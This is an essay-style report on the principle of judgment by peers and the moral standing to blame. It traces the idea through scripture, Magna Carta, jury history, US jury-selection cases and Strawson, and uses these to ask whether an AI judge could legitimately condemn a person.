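# Judgment by peers: whether only fellow members of the moral community may condemn a person

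## The claim that only fellow members may judge

Judgment by peers is the principle that a person accused of wrongdoing should answer to people of the same standing, not to a superior or an outsider. Its best-known form is the jury, in which ordinary citizens decide whether the accused is guilty. The principle is older than the modern jury, and over the centuries "peer" has meant anything from a fellow nobleman to any fellow citizen. Judgment by peers rests on the idea that only someone whom others could judge in turn, under the same rules and with comparable stakes, may legitimately judge a person. This report calls that idea the reciprocity requirement.

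Moral philosophers have a related debate about standing, the entitlement to blame someone or call them to account, as distinct from being right about what they did. Artificial intelligence has given both debates a new case. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti, who studies juries, describes the use of AI in American courts in 2026. Risk-assessment tools help judges decide on bail, lawyers and judges look up precedents with AI, a few judges are trying it out to formulate rulings, and AI tools have stood in for jurors in simulations. Chakravarti says the AI criminal judge seen in films is still science fiction. Whether it would be wrong to build one does not depend on whether anyone has. For this question, an AI judge can be any AI system whose output settles a case about a person, whether as judge, juror or arbitrator.

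### Two courts and one burglary

Suppose a man breaks into a house while the owners are away and takes some jewellery. The police find his fingerprints on the window frame, a neighbour recognises him, and a pawnbroker has his signature for one of the rings. Two courts hear the case on this evidence. In the first, twelve citizens from the district argue for an afternoon and find him guilty. In the second, an AI judge processes the evidence and returns the same verdict. He did it, so both courts are right, and both sentence him to two years in prison.

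Suppose also that, over thousands of cases, the second court's AI judge is at least as accurate as juries and no more biased. Much of the criticism of courtroom algorithms would then not apply. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, reviews the record of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. It more often wrongly rated Black people as high risk and white people as low risk, though the program's owner disputes much of the criticism. This is a grave complaint, but it would not apply to a tool that judged well. Susienka's main objection is that handing such decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even where human experts would have reached all the same conclusions. That objection would still apply to a better tool.

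In *No judicial drones*, a magazine article about judges and AI, Smith recalls Judge Hercules, whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined as having superhuman intelligence and unlimited time, long before anyone could think of building such a judge. Hercules would presumably judge a burglary case very well, but he might still not be the burglar's peer. The two courts are designed to separate the question of whether a judge is a peer from the question of skill.

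### Finding, predicting and condemning

Part of a criminal court's work is finding facts, such as that the accused was in the house and that the ring was not his. These findings are true or false, and it seems to matter little whether they come from a peer of the accused or from a fingerprint scanner, as long as the source is reliable.

Unlike condemnation, prediction concerns future conduct. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) defines sentencing algorithms as machine-learning tools that assess how likely a convicted person is to offend again if released on parole. A high score may be a reason to keep a burglar in prison, but it is not a form of blame. The score also rests largely on how other people have behaved. Susienka objects that a defendant deserves a judgment about the case in hand but receives "a report about people like me in certain limited respects".

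Condemnation is a verdict that a person did wrong and is to blame. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats conviction as condemnation in this sense, and holds that defendants are fit for trial only if they can understand that a conviction would condemn them as wrongdoers. A guilty verdict therefore means more than a finding that someone took a ring. A court could correctly find that a four-year-old took the ring, but condemning the child would make no sense.

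How much further it goes depends on what blame is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) groups the theories into families. On cognitive theories, to blame someone is to judge, for instance, that they acted badly and were responsible for it. One objection is that people can make this judgment without blaming: a burglar's accomplice may recognize that the burglary was wrong but feel only admiration for how neatly it went. Gary Watson also objected that such theories turn people who blame into "moral clerks, recording moral faults" from a detached standpoint. Emotional theories, which go back to P. F. Strawson, add resentment or indignation, responses that belong to people who are involved with one another.

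Whether the second court has condemned the burglar depends on what blame is. If blame is only a judgment, then an AI judge that can make the judgment has condemned the burglar, and the remaining question is whether it was entitled to. If blame also requires feeling, or a place among participants in human relationships, then a machine with neither has accurately stated the burglar's guilt but has not condemned anyone. The claim that a machine may not condemn would then be too weak, because such a machine is unable to.

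### Being right and being entitled

People often challenge each other's standing to blame. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* (2025) opens with stock phrases such as "Who are you to blame me?" and the line about casting the first stone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that someone who answers a critic with "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" denies the critic's right to make the criticism without denying that it is sound. An officer who orders a soldier to do something terrible is badly placed to blame him for obeying, although a civilian may blame him. According to *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, nearly everyone would admit that a person can deserve blame even if not everyone is well placed to deliver it.

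Courts observe the same distinction. Duff notes that the law bars some trials even where the prosecution could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, for example because the court lacks jurisdiction or the accused has diplomatic immunity. A court that went ahead anyway might reach a true verdict, but it would lack the authority to reach it.

Philosophers disagree about what standing is. Some treat it as a normative power, an ability that a person can exercise to change what someone else owes, somewhat as giving an order does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers Linda Radzik's thinner notion, on which standing is eligibility to blame. The thin notion suits the two courts better because it leaves open what makes a judge eligible.

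### Agents, patients and members

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and can deserve blame for doing wrong. Watson describes such a being as able to "act effectively and competently in moral matters". This is usually said to require capacities such as reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination. These requirements exclude earthquakes and mosquitoes, but whether children and psychopaths meet them is disputed.

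A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn is only a patient, because people have many duties to it but it has no duties to them yet. An agent that is not a patient is harder to picture. It could do wrong, but nobody could wrong it, and a penalty might not take away anything it cared about. A sophisticated AI might turn out to be only an agent, both an agent and a patient, or neither.

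The moral community consists of those who can make moral demands on one another and hold one another to them. A weaker form of agency may not be enough for membership. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) accepts that AI has what the philosopher James Moor called implicit ethical agency, meaning that it functions as a human agent would in a specific moral context, but denies that AI and humans can share the duties that depend on reciprocity.

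There may also be more than one such community. Duff gives the example of an academic who answers to students and colleagues for the quality of the teaching, but not for religious opinions, while a believer might have to answer to a priest and a congregation even for private thoughts. Whether someone is a fellow member therefore depends on which community is relevant. A visitor from abroad is the burglar's peer if that community is everyone capable of morality, but not if it is the citizens of the burglar's country.

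### The argument in steps

Chau (2012), in *Duff on the Legitimacy of Punishment of Socially Deprived Offenders*, lays out one of Duff's arguments as numbered premises, beginning with the claim that legitimate punishment requires the standing to blame. The argument concerns poor offenders in unjust societies, but the case against AI judges fits the same mould:

1. To condemn a person legitimately, a judge needs standing as well as accuracy.
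2. A judge has that standing only if others could judge the judge in turn, under the same rules and with comparable stakes.
3. Nobody could judge a machine in turn in that way.
4. Therefore a machine may not condemn a person, however accurate it is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who sees nothing wrong in the second court has to give up one of them.

Some philosophers would start with premise 1. Macalester Bell and Matt King, for example, have doubts about the idea of standing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading sceptics like them as holding that everyone has it, hypocrites and meddlers included. (Whether "everyone" would take in a machine is not something that debate had to settle.)

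Premise 2, the reciprocity requirement, is stronger than anything the familiar cases require. The hypocrite and the officer lose their standing through something they did, but the AI judge has done nothing of the kind. Under Premise 2, a judge must be open to judgment to have any standing in the first place. Chau reports a view of Duff's that is close to this. Duff treats blaming and calling to account as reciprocal, so people whom a state has not treated as citizens may refuse to account to it as citizens. The phrase "comparable stakes" sets a further condition, since a judge could be open to judgment and still have little to fear from it.

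The "could" in premise 3 can be read in two ways. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* treats the bar as permanent because a machine lacks the qualities that make up a human being, and so cannot change places with the person it decides about, as a bank employee can become a loan applicant. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) reaches a similar result for law. It argues that AI systems work from static frameworks and lack the capacity for reflection, so they cannot form the reciprocal relationship with a community on which the authority of legal judgment depends. This argument leaves more room for a machine without these limits. In the best-known version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would admit robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants.

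The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the standing must belong to whoever or whatever decides the case. Courts normally act in someone else's name. Chau imagines a man who has promised his parents that he will go to university, and whose sister comes on their behalf to hold him to it. She needs no claim of her own, because she is relying on theirs. If an AI judge could rely on the citizens' standing in the same way, it would not matter much that nobody could put the machine itself on trial. A defender of the argument therefore needs to explain why people cannot delegate condemning to a machine.

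### Five grounds for the requirement

There are at least five grounds for requiring that a judge be someone whom others could judge, and an AI judge might meet the condition set by one but not another. A ground excludes AI *in principle* if no possible machine could meet its condition, however engineers built it and whatever the law provided. Claiming that a ground does this is much stronger than claiming that present systems fail its condition.

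The first ground is *exposure*. Each of the twelve jurors could one day be charged with burglary under the same law, so she is subject to the rule she applies. This ground would exclude AI in principle only if no machine could ever be a defendant with something to lose comparable to two years of a man's life. If the only obstacle is that no statute allows machines to be charged, a legislature could remove it.

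*Accountability* concerns the judging itself. A juror who convicts out of spite, or sleeps through the neighbour's testimony, wrongs the burglar, and he can blame her for it. Chakravarti sees a jury's decision as showing a willingness to be accountable for imposing a punishment. Machines would be excluded in principle only if no machine could ever be a moral agent. The blame for a machine's careless verdict would then always have to fall on the people who made it or put it to use.

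Some writers care more about the judge's *understanding*, and hold that a judge must know what the penalty is like for the person who will undergo it. Susienka holds that someone facing life in prison deserves a decision-maker who appreciates the stakes for that particular life. Excluding machines in principle on this ground would mean that no machine could have what such appreciation requires, perhaps consciousness, a body, or a limited lifespan. Susienka cites Purves and colleagues, who say that robots cannot in principle have the abilities that moral judgment requires. Susienka claims only that the progress of AI agents gives no reason to presume that they will become capable of self-reflection and recognition.

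The *membership* ground holds that people may condemn a wrong only if it is their business. Duff argues that in a liberal democracy people answer for their crimes to their fellow citizens, who treat the wrong done to the householder as one they share. More recently, The Art of Crime (2025) also describes the wrongdoer's "fellows" as the ones who call the wrongdoer to account. This ground would exclude AI in principle only if it were impossible for a machine to belong to a political community. States decide whom to make a citizen, so the impossibility would have to come from something that citizenship presupposes, not from the present rules on nationality.

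The last ground, *authorship*, treats the verdict as an act of self-rule. In a democracy, Duff writes, the law claims to be one that citizens make for themselves and impose on themselves, and a jury's verdict can be seen as the final step in imposing it. For this ground to exclude AI judges in principle, it would have to be impossible for a people to govern itself through one under any arrangement, even if the people had voted for the arrangement, written the judge's instructions and could overturn its verdicts. The obstacle would then come from the nature of self-rule rather than from anything machines lack, so it would apply equally to Hercules and to a machine with a rich inner life, unless that machine were a citizen.

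## Judgment by equals, from scripture and rank to the modern jury

The word "peer" comes from the Latin *par*, meaning equal, but does not specify in what respect the judge and the accused should be equal. At different times the answer has been experience, human nature, rank, foreignness and citizenship. Several of the texts behind these answers are not about courts, and some give reasons that have little to do with whether anyone could judge the judge.

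### Scripture and the rabbis

In the Gospel of Matthew (7:1-5), Jesus tells his listeners not to judge, "for by the standard you judge you will be judged". He then mocks a man who offers to take a speck out of his brother's eye while he has a beam of wood in his own. The man may help once he has removed the beam, because then he will see clearly, so the passage doesn't forbid all judging, although people often cite it as if it did. The reason for removing the beam first is accuracy. The warning about the standard is closer to the exposure ground, since whoever judges will face judgment too. On the usual reading, though, that judgment will come from God, not from the person condemned. A harsh judge therefore has reason to be afraid, but it doesn't follow that he had no right to judge.

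In Pirkei Avot (2:4), a collection of rabbinic sayings, the sage Hillel says, "Do not judge your fellow man until you have reached his place." intertextual.bible's *Texts in Conversation* pairs this saying with the passage from Matthew and treats both as teaching "measure for measure", the idea that people receive the kind of judgment they give. That reading fits Matthew better, because Hillel's saying doesn't threaten the judge. It concerns what the judge should have been through first, so it belongs with the understanding ground. The saying follows a warning not to separate oneself from the community. A comment on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, explains that warning as a call to share in the community's troubles.

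Hillel's condition can be read strictly or loosely, depending on how near a judge must come to the other person's place. On a strict reading, it forbids all judging, because nobody has exactly another person's upbringing and temptations, and no court could follow it. On a looser reading, a judge who has been poor may have come near enough to judge a poor thief, while a judge who has always been rich has not. The condition can therefore distinguish between two judges who are equally subject to the law against theft.

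The rabbis also made a rule for courts that many readers have understood in a similar way. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, a compilation of Jewish law and debate, the tractate Sanhedrin (36b) forbids appointing an aged man, a eunuch or a childless man to the Sanhedrin, the court that heard capital cases. Rabbi Judah adds a cruel man. According to the translator's note, such men more or less lack paternal tenderness. A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Horayot.1.4* also says that a childless old man is excluded because he never raised children. The rule is reversed when someone is accused of enticing others into idolatry, because scripture commands the court not to spare him.

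On this explanation, the rule is meant to provide judges disposed to mercy. It does not make them equals of the accused, since a childless defendant would face a court of fathers. Wilfand (2024), in *The Rabbinic Ban on Childless Judges Serving on the Sanhedrin*, disputes the explanation, arguing that medieval and later commentators supplied the link with compassion and that the ban originally concerned the social and religious status of childless men. Some sources from the Roman Empire of the first and second centuries likewise treat fatherhood as a key qualification for public roles.

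The list in Horayot gives Wilfand some support, since it puts the childless elder beside converts and people of illegitimate birth, whose exclusion was plainly based on status. The exception for the enticer counts against Wilfand, because it seems to assume that the excluded men would be harsher, although it may apply only to Rabbi Judah's cruel man. Sanhedrin 36b also requires judges in capital cases to be of unblemished descent, and one rabbi derives this from a verse in which judges share Moses's burden "with" him and so must be like him. This argument does not require judges to be like the accused.

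Christian theology had a harder case, because its God judges everyone and nobody can judge him. According to John 5:27, the Father gave the Son the power to judge "because He is the Son of man", which seems to mean that the judge of humanity must be human. Thomas Aquinas discussed the verse in the thirteenth century in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 59. Christ's judiciary power*). He reports the objection of John Chrysostom, a fourth-century preacher, that if human nature conferred the power to judge, every human being would have it. Chrysostom avoided the problem by joining "because He is the Son of man" to the next words, "wonder not at this".

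Aquinas kept the usual wording but accepted the objection. He held that Christ's authority as a man comes from his position as head of the Church, not from human nature as such. Christ's kinship with the people he judges matters because it makes him easier to face. Aquinas wrote that God judges people through a man so that the judgment may be "sweeter to men", and he quoted the Letter to the Hebrews on a high priest who can feel compassion because he has faced every human temptation, though without sin.

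Aquinas also quotes Augustine's remark that the judge at the end of time will be one "who stood before a judge". In Aquinas's view, Christ partly earned the office by suffering an unjust condemnation. The judge in this tradition therefore shares the nature of the people before him and has suffered as they might, but they cannot judge him in turn at the Last Judgment. Aquinas holds that human judges exercise God's authority, which is committed to them for the people under their jurisdiction and does not come from being equal to the accused.

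### Equals in rank

In clause 39 of Magna Carta (1215), King John promised not to imprison, dispossess, outlaw or exile any free man except by the lawful judgment of his peers or by the law of the land. Devlin (1956), an English High Court judge, ends his public lectures *Trial by Jury* by quoting the clause in Latin and calling it a beacon tended for seven centuries. But the clause could not have promised a criminal jury, because on Devlin's own chronology people accused of serious crimes still underwent trial by ordeal when John sealed the charter in June. The Church withdrew its clergy from ordeals that November, and only then did English judges begin to use juries to decide guilt.

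"Peers" in the charter meant people of the same rank. Under clause 21, earls and barons could be fined only by their peers. The king granted the charter's liberties to "all the free men of our kingdom", in the Magna Carta Project's translation. This excluded the villeins, the unfree peasants who made up much of the population.

In the 1936 House of Lords debate *Trial of Peers Abolition of Privilege* (UK Parliament), Viscount Sankey, a former Lord Chancellor, explained why the barons had wanted protection. Henry II and Edward I had created a class of royal officials to extend the reach of the king's courts, and the great barons did not trust these officials to try them. A conviction for treason or felony could also ruin a noble family, because it affected both the family's property and the right to inherit. Sankey argued that neither danger remained and that the ordinary courts should try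 lords.

A fatal car collision prompted the debate. Lord de Clifford had been tried for manslaughter before the House of Lords in December 1935 and acquitted. Some eighty-five peers sat, and fourteen judges left their usual work to attend. The trial cost about £700, and Sankey thought an ordinary court could have held it for £35. The accused could not challenge any of the peers judging him, and no peer could waive the privilege. The privilege was also arbitrary, since a lord who stole a silver matchbox would go before the Lords, but one who swindled the public out of hundreds of thousands of pounds would go to the Old Bailey, because the law classed the theft as a felony and the swindle as a misdemeanour. Paley (2013), in *The Dying Embers of an Outdated Privilege*, calls the trial an anachronism, though such trials had once been powerful displays of the aristocracy's place in society. It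 was the last such trial, and UK Parliament dates the abolition of these trials to 1948.

The House of Lords met the reciprocity requirement almost perfectly, since any of the eighty-five could have killed someone on the road and been tried as de Clifford was, before the same House and under the same rules. To outsiders, the arrangement could look like a class protecting its own members. Being open to judgment in turn counts for less when only one's friends will ever do the judging.

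Lord Cornwallis, who opposed Sankey's bill, called a man's right to trial by his peers, "in whatever station of life", a most desirable principle, and complained that lords would now be the only people without it. His objection is good if a peer is still someone of equal rank, but not if a peer is a fellow subject, because an Old Bailey jury would have given a lord twelve of those. The older meaning had never been quite consistent. The privilege extended to peers' wives, but no woman could sit in the House of Lords until 1958, so a countess would have been tried by her equals in rank in a House where she could not sit herself.

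Requiring judges of equal rank also fails for a monarch, who has no equals. When Parliament's court put Charles I on trial in 1649, he refused to plead and denied that any court on earth could try a king. If only people of equal rank may judge, his objection had some force, and no one could judge the most powerful person in the country.

Under an English statute of 1354, a foreigner in a dispute with an English person could have a jury of half Englishmen and half foreigners, known as a jury *de medietate linguae*, "of half tongue". Foreigners on criminal charges came to have it too, and it lasted until 1870. The foreign jurors only had to be aliens, so a merchant from Florence might face six Flemings. Like him, they were strangers in England, dependent on the goodwill of people who might dislike foreigners. The king also had a practical motive, since merchants would hesitate to trade in a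 country where they expected to lose every lawsuit. The legal scholar Marianne Constable, in *The Law of the Other* (1994), connects the mixed jury with an older idea that people live under the law of their own community wherever they go. On that account, the foreign jurors were there partly because they knew a different law, and not only to ensure fairness to an individual.

### A jury that nobody designed

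Devlin's history of the ordinary English jury gives reason to doubt that it was founded on a principle of equality. Devlin says the jury is what it is because it grew that way, and calls its invention by a lawgiver "inconceivable". Anyone who proposed it from scratch would seem to be recommending that twelve people with no experience of weighing evidence should hear a long and intricate case, without taking notes, and then all agree within an hour or two.

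The first jurors were sources of information. Norman kings made local men swear to tell what they knew, for example when compiling the Domesday Book, a survey of English land. Henry II used the same method to settle disputes over land. The jurors were neighbours who already knew whose field it was. Anyone who didn't know the facts had to step down, whereas today knowledge of the case would disqualify a juror. A party won once twelve jurors had sworn in his favour. When trial by ordeal ended, judges on circuit had full gaols and no way to try the prisoners, so they asked the neighbours about guilt as well.

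A prisoner could be tried by jury only if he agreed to "put himself upon his country", meaning the neighbourhood. But a prisoner who refused could stay in gaol until he changed his mind, and courts later had such prisoners pressed under heavy weights. Consent given under such threats cannot give anyone much of a right to judge, even though it came from the accused himself.

Medieval jurors, unlike modern ones, could also be judged for their verdicts. In land cases, a larger jury, called the jury of attaint, could find that the first jurors had sworn falsely, and they then faced heavy penalties. Devlin says jurors had to own property partly because men of property were easy to fine. The courts gave up this kind of control after 1670, when a London court fined a jury for acquitting the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison rather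 than pay, and Chief Justice Vaughan freed him on the principle that a court may not punish jurors for their verdict.

Juries became a better protection against the Crown because nobody could hold them accountable for acquitting. This is a problem for the accountability ground. A modern juror can go to prison for taking a bribe, but not for being wrong, and the jury gives no reasons. Devlin calls it an oracle without the right to be ambiguous. Other people can still blame a juror morally if they learn how she voted. But an AI judge that published its reasons would explain its decisions more fully than any English jury does.

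Devlin does not conclude from the jury's accidental origin that it is pointless. People have kept it deliberately, and they may have had good reasons that its founders never considered.

### Four philosophers on facing one's equals

Montesquieu gave one such reason in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in a chapter on the English constitution (XI.6). He wanted courts made up of people drawn from the population for a limited time, rather than a permanent body, so that citizens would fear the office and not particular men. He thought judges should also be of the same condition as the accused, so that the accused would not think he had fallen into the hands of people inclined to harm him. Nobles should likewise be tried by nobles, because the people might envy them.

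Of the five grounds, exposure is the closest to Montesquieu's argument, because a judge who will soon be an ordinary citizen again has reason not to abuse the law. But Montesquieu is concerned about hostile judges, and he does not argue that a fair judge of another rank would lack standing. He wanted judges to add nothing of their own to the law, and compared them to a mouth that pronounces its words. A machine with no class hatred would address part of his concern, but not the part about permanent power, because someone would control the machine from one year to the next.

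For Kant, the issue was who is acting when a court finds someone guilty. In section 49 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argues that neither the lawgiver nor the ruler may judge. The people judges itself through a jury of fellow citizens, whom it chooses to represent it for the occasion. He relies on a principle stated a few pages earlier, that nobody can do himself an injustice by what he decides about himself. A ruler who gave the verdict might wrong the subject, but a verdict given by the people is in some sense also the accused's own, because he is one of its members. This is the authorship ground, and it requires membership because the people can say "we" only about its own members.

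Kant adds that judging would be beneath a head of state, because it would put him in a position where he could do wrong and face an appeal. This seems to be a trace of the accountability ground, on which a judge should be someone who can be in the wrong. He also accepts that the people judge only indirectly, through a representative, which matters for the question of delegation. The passage doesn't make clear whether the representative has to be a fellow citizen because only citizens can represent a people, or because Kant knew of nothing else that could do the job. His "people" also left out many of those subject to its verdicts. He denied women, servants and many labourers the status of active citizens, so a maid tried for theft would have been judged on behalf of a people whose decisions she had no vote in.

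In section 228 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel argues from the accused person's point of view. He says that a party to a case has a right to be able to trust the minds of those who decide it, and that this trust rests mainly on their being the party's equals in social position. He worries about law becoming the private property of a profession. If only lawyers understand the law, other people may be present in the courtroom, but what happens to them there is a kind of external fate.

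This draws on both the understanding and authorship grounds, but the understanding required is mostly that of the accused, who must be able to recognise his own way of thinking in the people who judge him. But people do not always trust their equals. A defendant with a bad name in a small town might well prefer a stranger, or a machine. A follower of Hegel would probably reply that Hegel meant the accused's ability to see the verdict as one he might have reached himself in the jury's place, rather than confidence in a reliable instrument.

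In *Democracy in America* (1835), Tocqueville treated the jury as above all a political institution. He argued that whoever punishes criminals is the real master of society, so a people that sits on juries governs itself, as it does when it votes. This is the idea of authorship again, now framed in terms of power. He was more sure that juries were good for the jurors, who learned law and responsibility from serving, than that they were good for the parties to a case.

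Tocqueville also came very close to the reciprocity requirement when he said that jury service teaches people fairness, because each learns to judge his neighbour as he would wish to be judged himself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's role-reversible reading of the jury, proposed in 2019, returns to this idea. But Tocqueville thought that civil juries especially taught this lesson, because almost anyone may have to face a lawsuit, while few people expect to face a criminal charge. The jurors in a burglary trial may all be liable to prosecution for burglary and still feel certain that it will never happen to them.

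Jurors in criminal cases against motorists can imagine themselves in the dock, and Devlin considered this a defect of the system. Lord Justice Scrutton, another English judge, had noticed that juries were hard on motorists when few jurors owned cars. Once about half of them drove, it became very difficult to get a jury to convict a motorist of a crime. Devlin found the same thing thirty years later, and thought that a juror who can picture himself in the accused's situation finds it hard to be firm.

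If exposure gives a person standing to condemn, drivers should have been the best people to condemn reckless driving, yet they were reluctant to do it. A defender of exposure can answer that people may be entitled to condemn without being willing to, and that the juries may have been right about the law. Devlin similarly allows that a law jurors keep refusing to enforce should be reconsidered. But the jurors did not have to imagine themselves in the place of the people the drivers had injured, and may have found it easier to identify with the drivers.

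### From equal rank to a cross-section

In Devlin's day, English jurors were not the equals of everyone they tried. He described the jury as "predominantly male, middle-aged, middle-minded and middle-class". This was mainly because jurors had to own property or be householders, which excluded most adults. Devlin hesitated to recommend a change while verdicts had to be unanimous, because a more varied jury might find it harder to agree. Parliament opened jury service to people on the electoral roll in the 1970s, after England had begun to accept majority verdicts.

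In the United States, the question arose much earlier, over race. Taylor Strauder, a Black man, was tried for murder in West Virginia, where only white men could be jurors. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It described a jury as the "peers or equals" of the accused, meaning neighbours, fellows and people with the same legal status, and said that excluding Black citizens by law branded them as inferior. Equality of legal status had replaced equality of rank, but the Court said a state could still limit juries to men, property owners or people with some education.

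Women had to wait almost another century. In 1961 the Court upheld Gwendolyn Hoyt's conviction for murdering her husband, although the jury was all male and Florida called women for jury service only if they had volunteered. It changed course in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975). Louisiana had a similar rule, and Billy Taylor's jury came from a group with no women, even though women were 53 per cent of those eligible in the district. As a man, Taylor could not complain that the jury excluded people like him, but the Court held that he had a right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, and that leaving out women violated it.

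*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) concerned how jurors are chosen from the group the court has assembled. Each side could use peremptory challenges to remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. James Batson, a Black man, was on trial for burglary, and the prosecutor used these challenges to remove all four Black people in the group. The Court ruled that a prosecutor may not remove jurors because of their race. If the defence can point to signs of this, the prosecutor has to offer a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The Court was concerned for the people excluded from the jury and for public confidence in trials, as well as for Batson.

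In all three cases, the Court denied that a defendant has a right to jurors like himself. *Taylor* requires a fair cross-section in the jury pool but not on the jury of twelve, since even a fair draw will often produce twelve people who do not mirror the community. A right to similar jurors would also raise deeper problems. Everyone belongs to many groups, so courts would have to decide whether a young Catholic farmer's peers are the young, the Catholics or the farmers. Two people on trial together might be entitled to different juries. Judges would have to assume that jurors decide as members of their race or sex, which *Batson* forbids prosecutors to assume. If applied consistently, the right would have each group tried by its own members, much as lords were once tried in the House of Lords.

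American law therefore applies the idea of a peer to the jury as a whole. The jury speaks for a community that includes the accused, even if no juror resembles them. This fits the membership and authorship grounds much better than the understanding ground, which would favour at least some jurors who knew what the accused's life was like.

### One Black member in the pool

Researchers can test whether a jury's make-up changes its verdicts. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2012, studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake, between 2000 and 2010. They compared cases by who was in the jury pool, the group of usually fewer than thirty people from which the court picked a jury of six. Who turned up on a given day was largely chance, so cases with and without Black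 people in the pool should have been alike in other ways. Comparing the seated juries would have been misleading, because lawyers choose jurors with the case and the defendant in mind.

About four in ten jury pools had no Black members. In those cases, juries convicted 81 per cent of Black defendants and 66 per cent of white ones. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated gap was 16 percentage points. When the pool had at least one Black member, juries convicted 71 per cent of Black defendants and 73 per cent of white ones.

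This is strong evidence that an all-white pool was bad for Black defendants, at least in these two counties, but weaker evidence for judgment by peers. The pools with Black members usually had only one or two, and some never reached the jury, though their presence could still change which other jurors the lawyers removed. The conviction rate for white defendants also rose, which same-race sympathy would not easily explain. Conviction rates cannot show which verdicts were correct. If all-white pools led to more wrongful convictions of Black defendants, the complaint is about accuracy, as it was with COMPAS, and that reason for wanting mixed juries does not depend on anyone's standing.

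### Defendants who could not be jurors

Some people face juries on which they could not sit. In England a child can be guilty of a crime from the age of ten, but jurors must be at least eighteen. In 1993 two eleven-year-old boys stood trial in Preston for the murder of a two-year-old, James Bulger, before a jury of adults. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that the trial had been unfair, because the boys could not take an effective part in such a formal and public hearing. The court did not object to the jurors being adults. Some American communities run youth courts in which teenagers decide how to deal with other teenagers, mostly those who have already admitted minor offences.

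Adult jurors have at least been children, so in Hillel's terms they have been somewhere near the accused's place, though nobody could now try them as eleven-year-olds. The usual justification for leaving children off juries is that they are not yet competent to judge, and few people think this makes it wrong for adults to judge them. Children do get a turn at judging, but only later, when they are old enough to serve.

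American juries consist of citizens, so a non-citizen defendant is never judged by other non-citizens. In 2013 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have let lawful permanent residents serve, on the ground that jury service, like voting, belongs to citizens. England draws its jurors from the electoral roll, which includes Irish citizens and many Commonwealth citizens. In an American court, a citizen and a foreigner on trial for the same burglary face the same criminal law, but a conviction may also lead to the foreigner's deportation, even if he has lived in the country since infancy. No juror could be deported, so the jurors' stakes are not comparable with his, and he had no vote on the law they are applying. If a fair conviction of a foreigner is still legitimate, then either "comparable stakes" has to be a loose condition or the authorship ground cannot be necessary for every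 legitimate verdict.

The third group, people with felony convictions, has lost its place on juries. Federal courts and most American states exclude them, in many places for life. The legal scholar Brian Kalt estimated in 2003 that these rules shut out more than 6 per cent of American adults and about 30 per cent of Black men. Under these rules, the people who best know what prison is like cannot judge a defendant with a criminal record. Supporters of the exclusion say such jurors would lack integrity or be biased against the prosecution. The concern about bias resembles Devlin's complaint about motorists, though drivers are still allowed on juries in dangerous driving cases.

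All three groups can be judged but may not judge. The reciprocity requirement concerns the reverse case, someone who may judge but cannot be judged. The jurors who try a child, a foreigner or a former prisoner could all face prosecution themselves, so these trials meet the requirement's central demand, even where they do not fully fit its wording about the same rules and comparable stakes. They do count against a stronger principle, that the judge and the accused must always be able to swap roles. An AI judge would be in the opposite position from the child or the foreigner, so their cases are not a precedent for it.

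A closer precedent is James I's claim in 1607 that he could decide cases in person, since the law was founded on reason and he had as much reason as the judges. Edward Coke, his chief justice of the Common Pleas, replied that he could not, because deciding cases required a trained legal reason that took long study to acquire. A machine that knew the law well enough would satisfy that condition. But in his report of the dispute, Coke also cites an earlier chief justice, who told Edward IV that the king may not arrest a suspect himself, as a subject may, because the victim of a wrongful arrest would have no remedy against him. Legal training would not have solved this problem for James, just as accuracy alone does not solve it for a machine unless the person it wrongs can seek a remedy from someone else.

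## Who has standing to blame: moral philosophy since 1962

The question of who may judge also arises outside courts, whenever one person blames another. Much of the current moral philosophy on this question goes back to a lecture on a different subject.

### Resentment and management

P. F. Strawson gave a lecture on free will in 1962 and published it as *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Philosophers disagreed over whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism were true, which means roughly that earlier causes settle everything people do. One side defended blame and punishment by arguing that they improve behaviour. The other replied that this was the wrong sort of reason, and that deserving blame requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked what it is like to be involved with other people.

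Someone who treads on a man's hand while trying to help him may hurt him as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. They respond to the good or ill will that people show and express a demand for some degree of regard. People make this demand for themselves, and resent those who ignore it. They also make it for others, as when a neighbour is indignant about a burglary, and they accept it from others, which is why they can feel guilt.

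Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", excuse an act without changing how anyone sees the person. Others, such as "He's only a child", suggest that the person is not a suitable object of resentment at all. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love for him. They can fight or negotiate with him, but cannot really quarrel or reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards normal adults for a time, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement.

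In Strawson's view, to condemn a burglar is to go on seeing him as a member of the moral community who has offended against its demands. A court that locked him up only to reduce burglary would be managing him rather than condemning him. Strawson did not think condemning required strong feeling. He said that people can be ready to see an offender punished without any "indignant boilings", so a juror who feels nothing may still condemn. This matters for an AI judge, which might be able only to manage offenders if condemning them took strong feeling.

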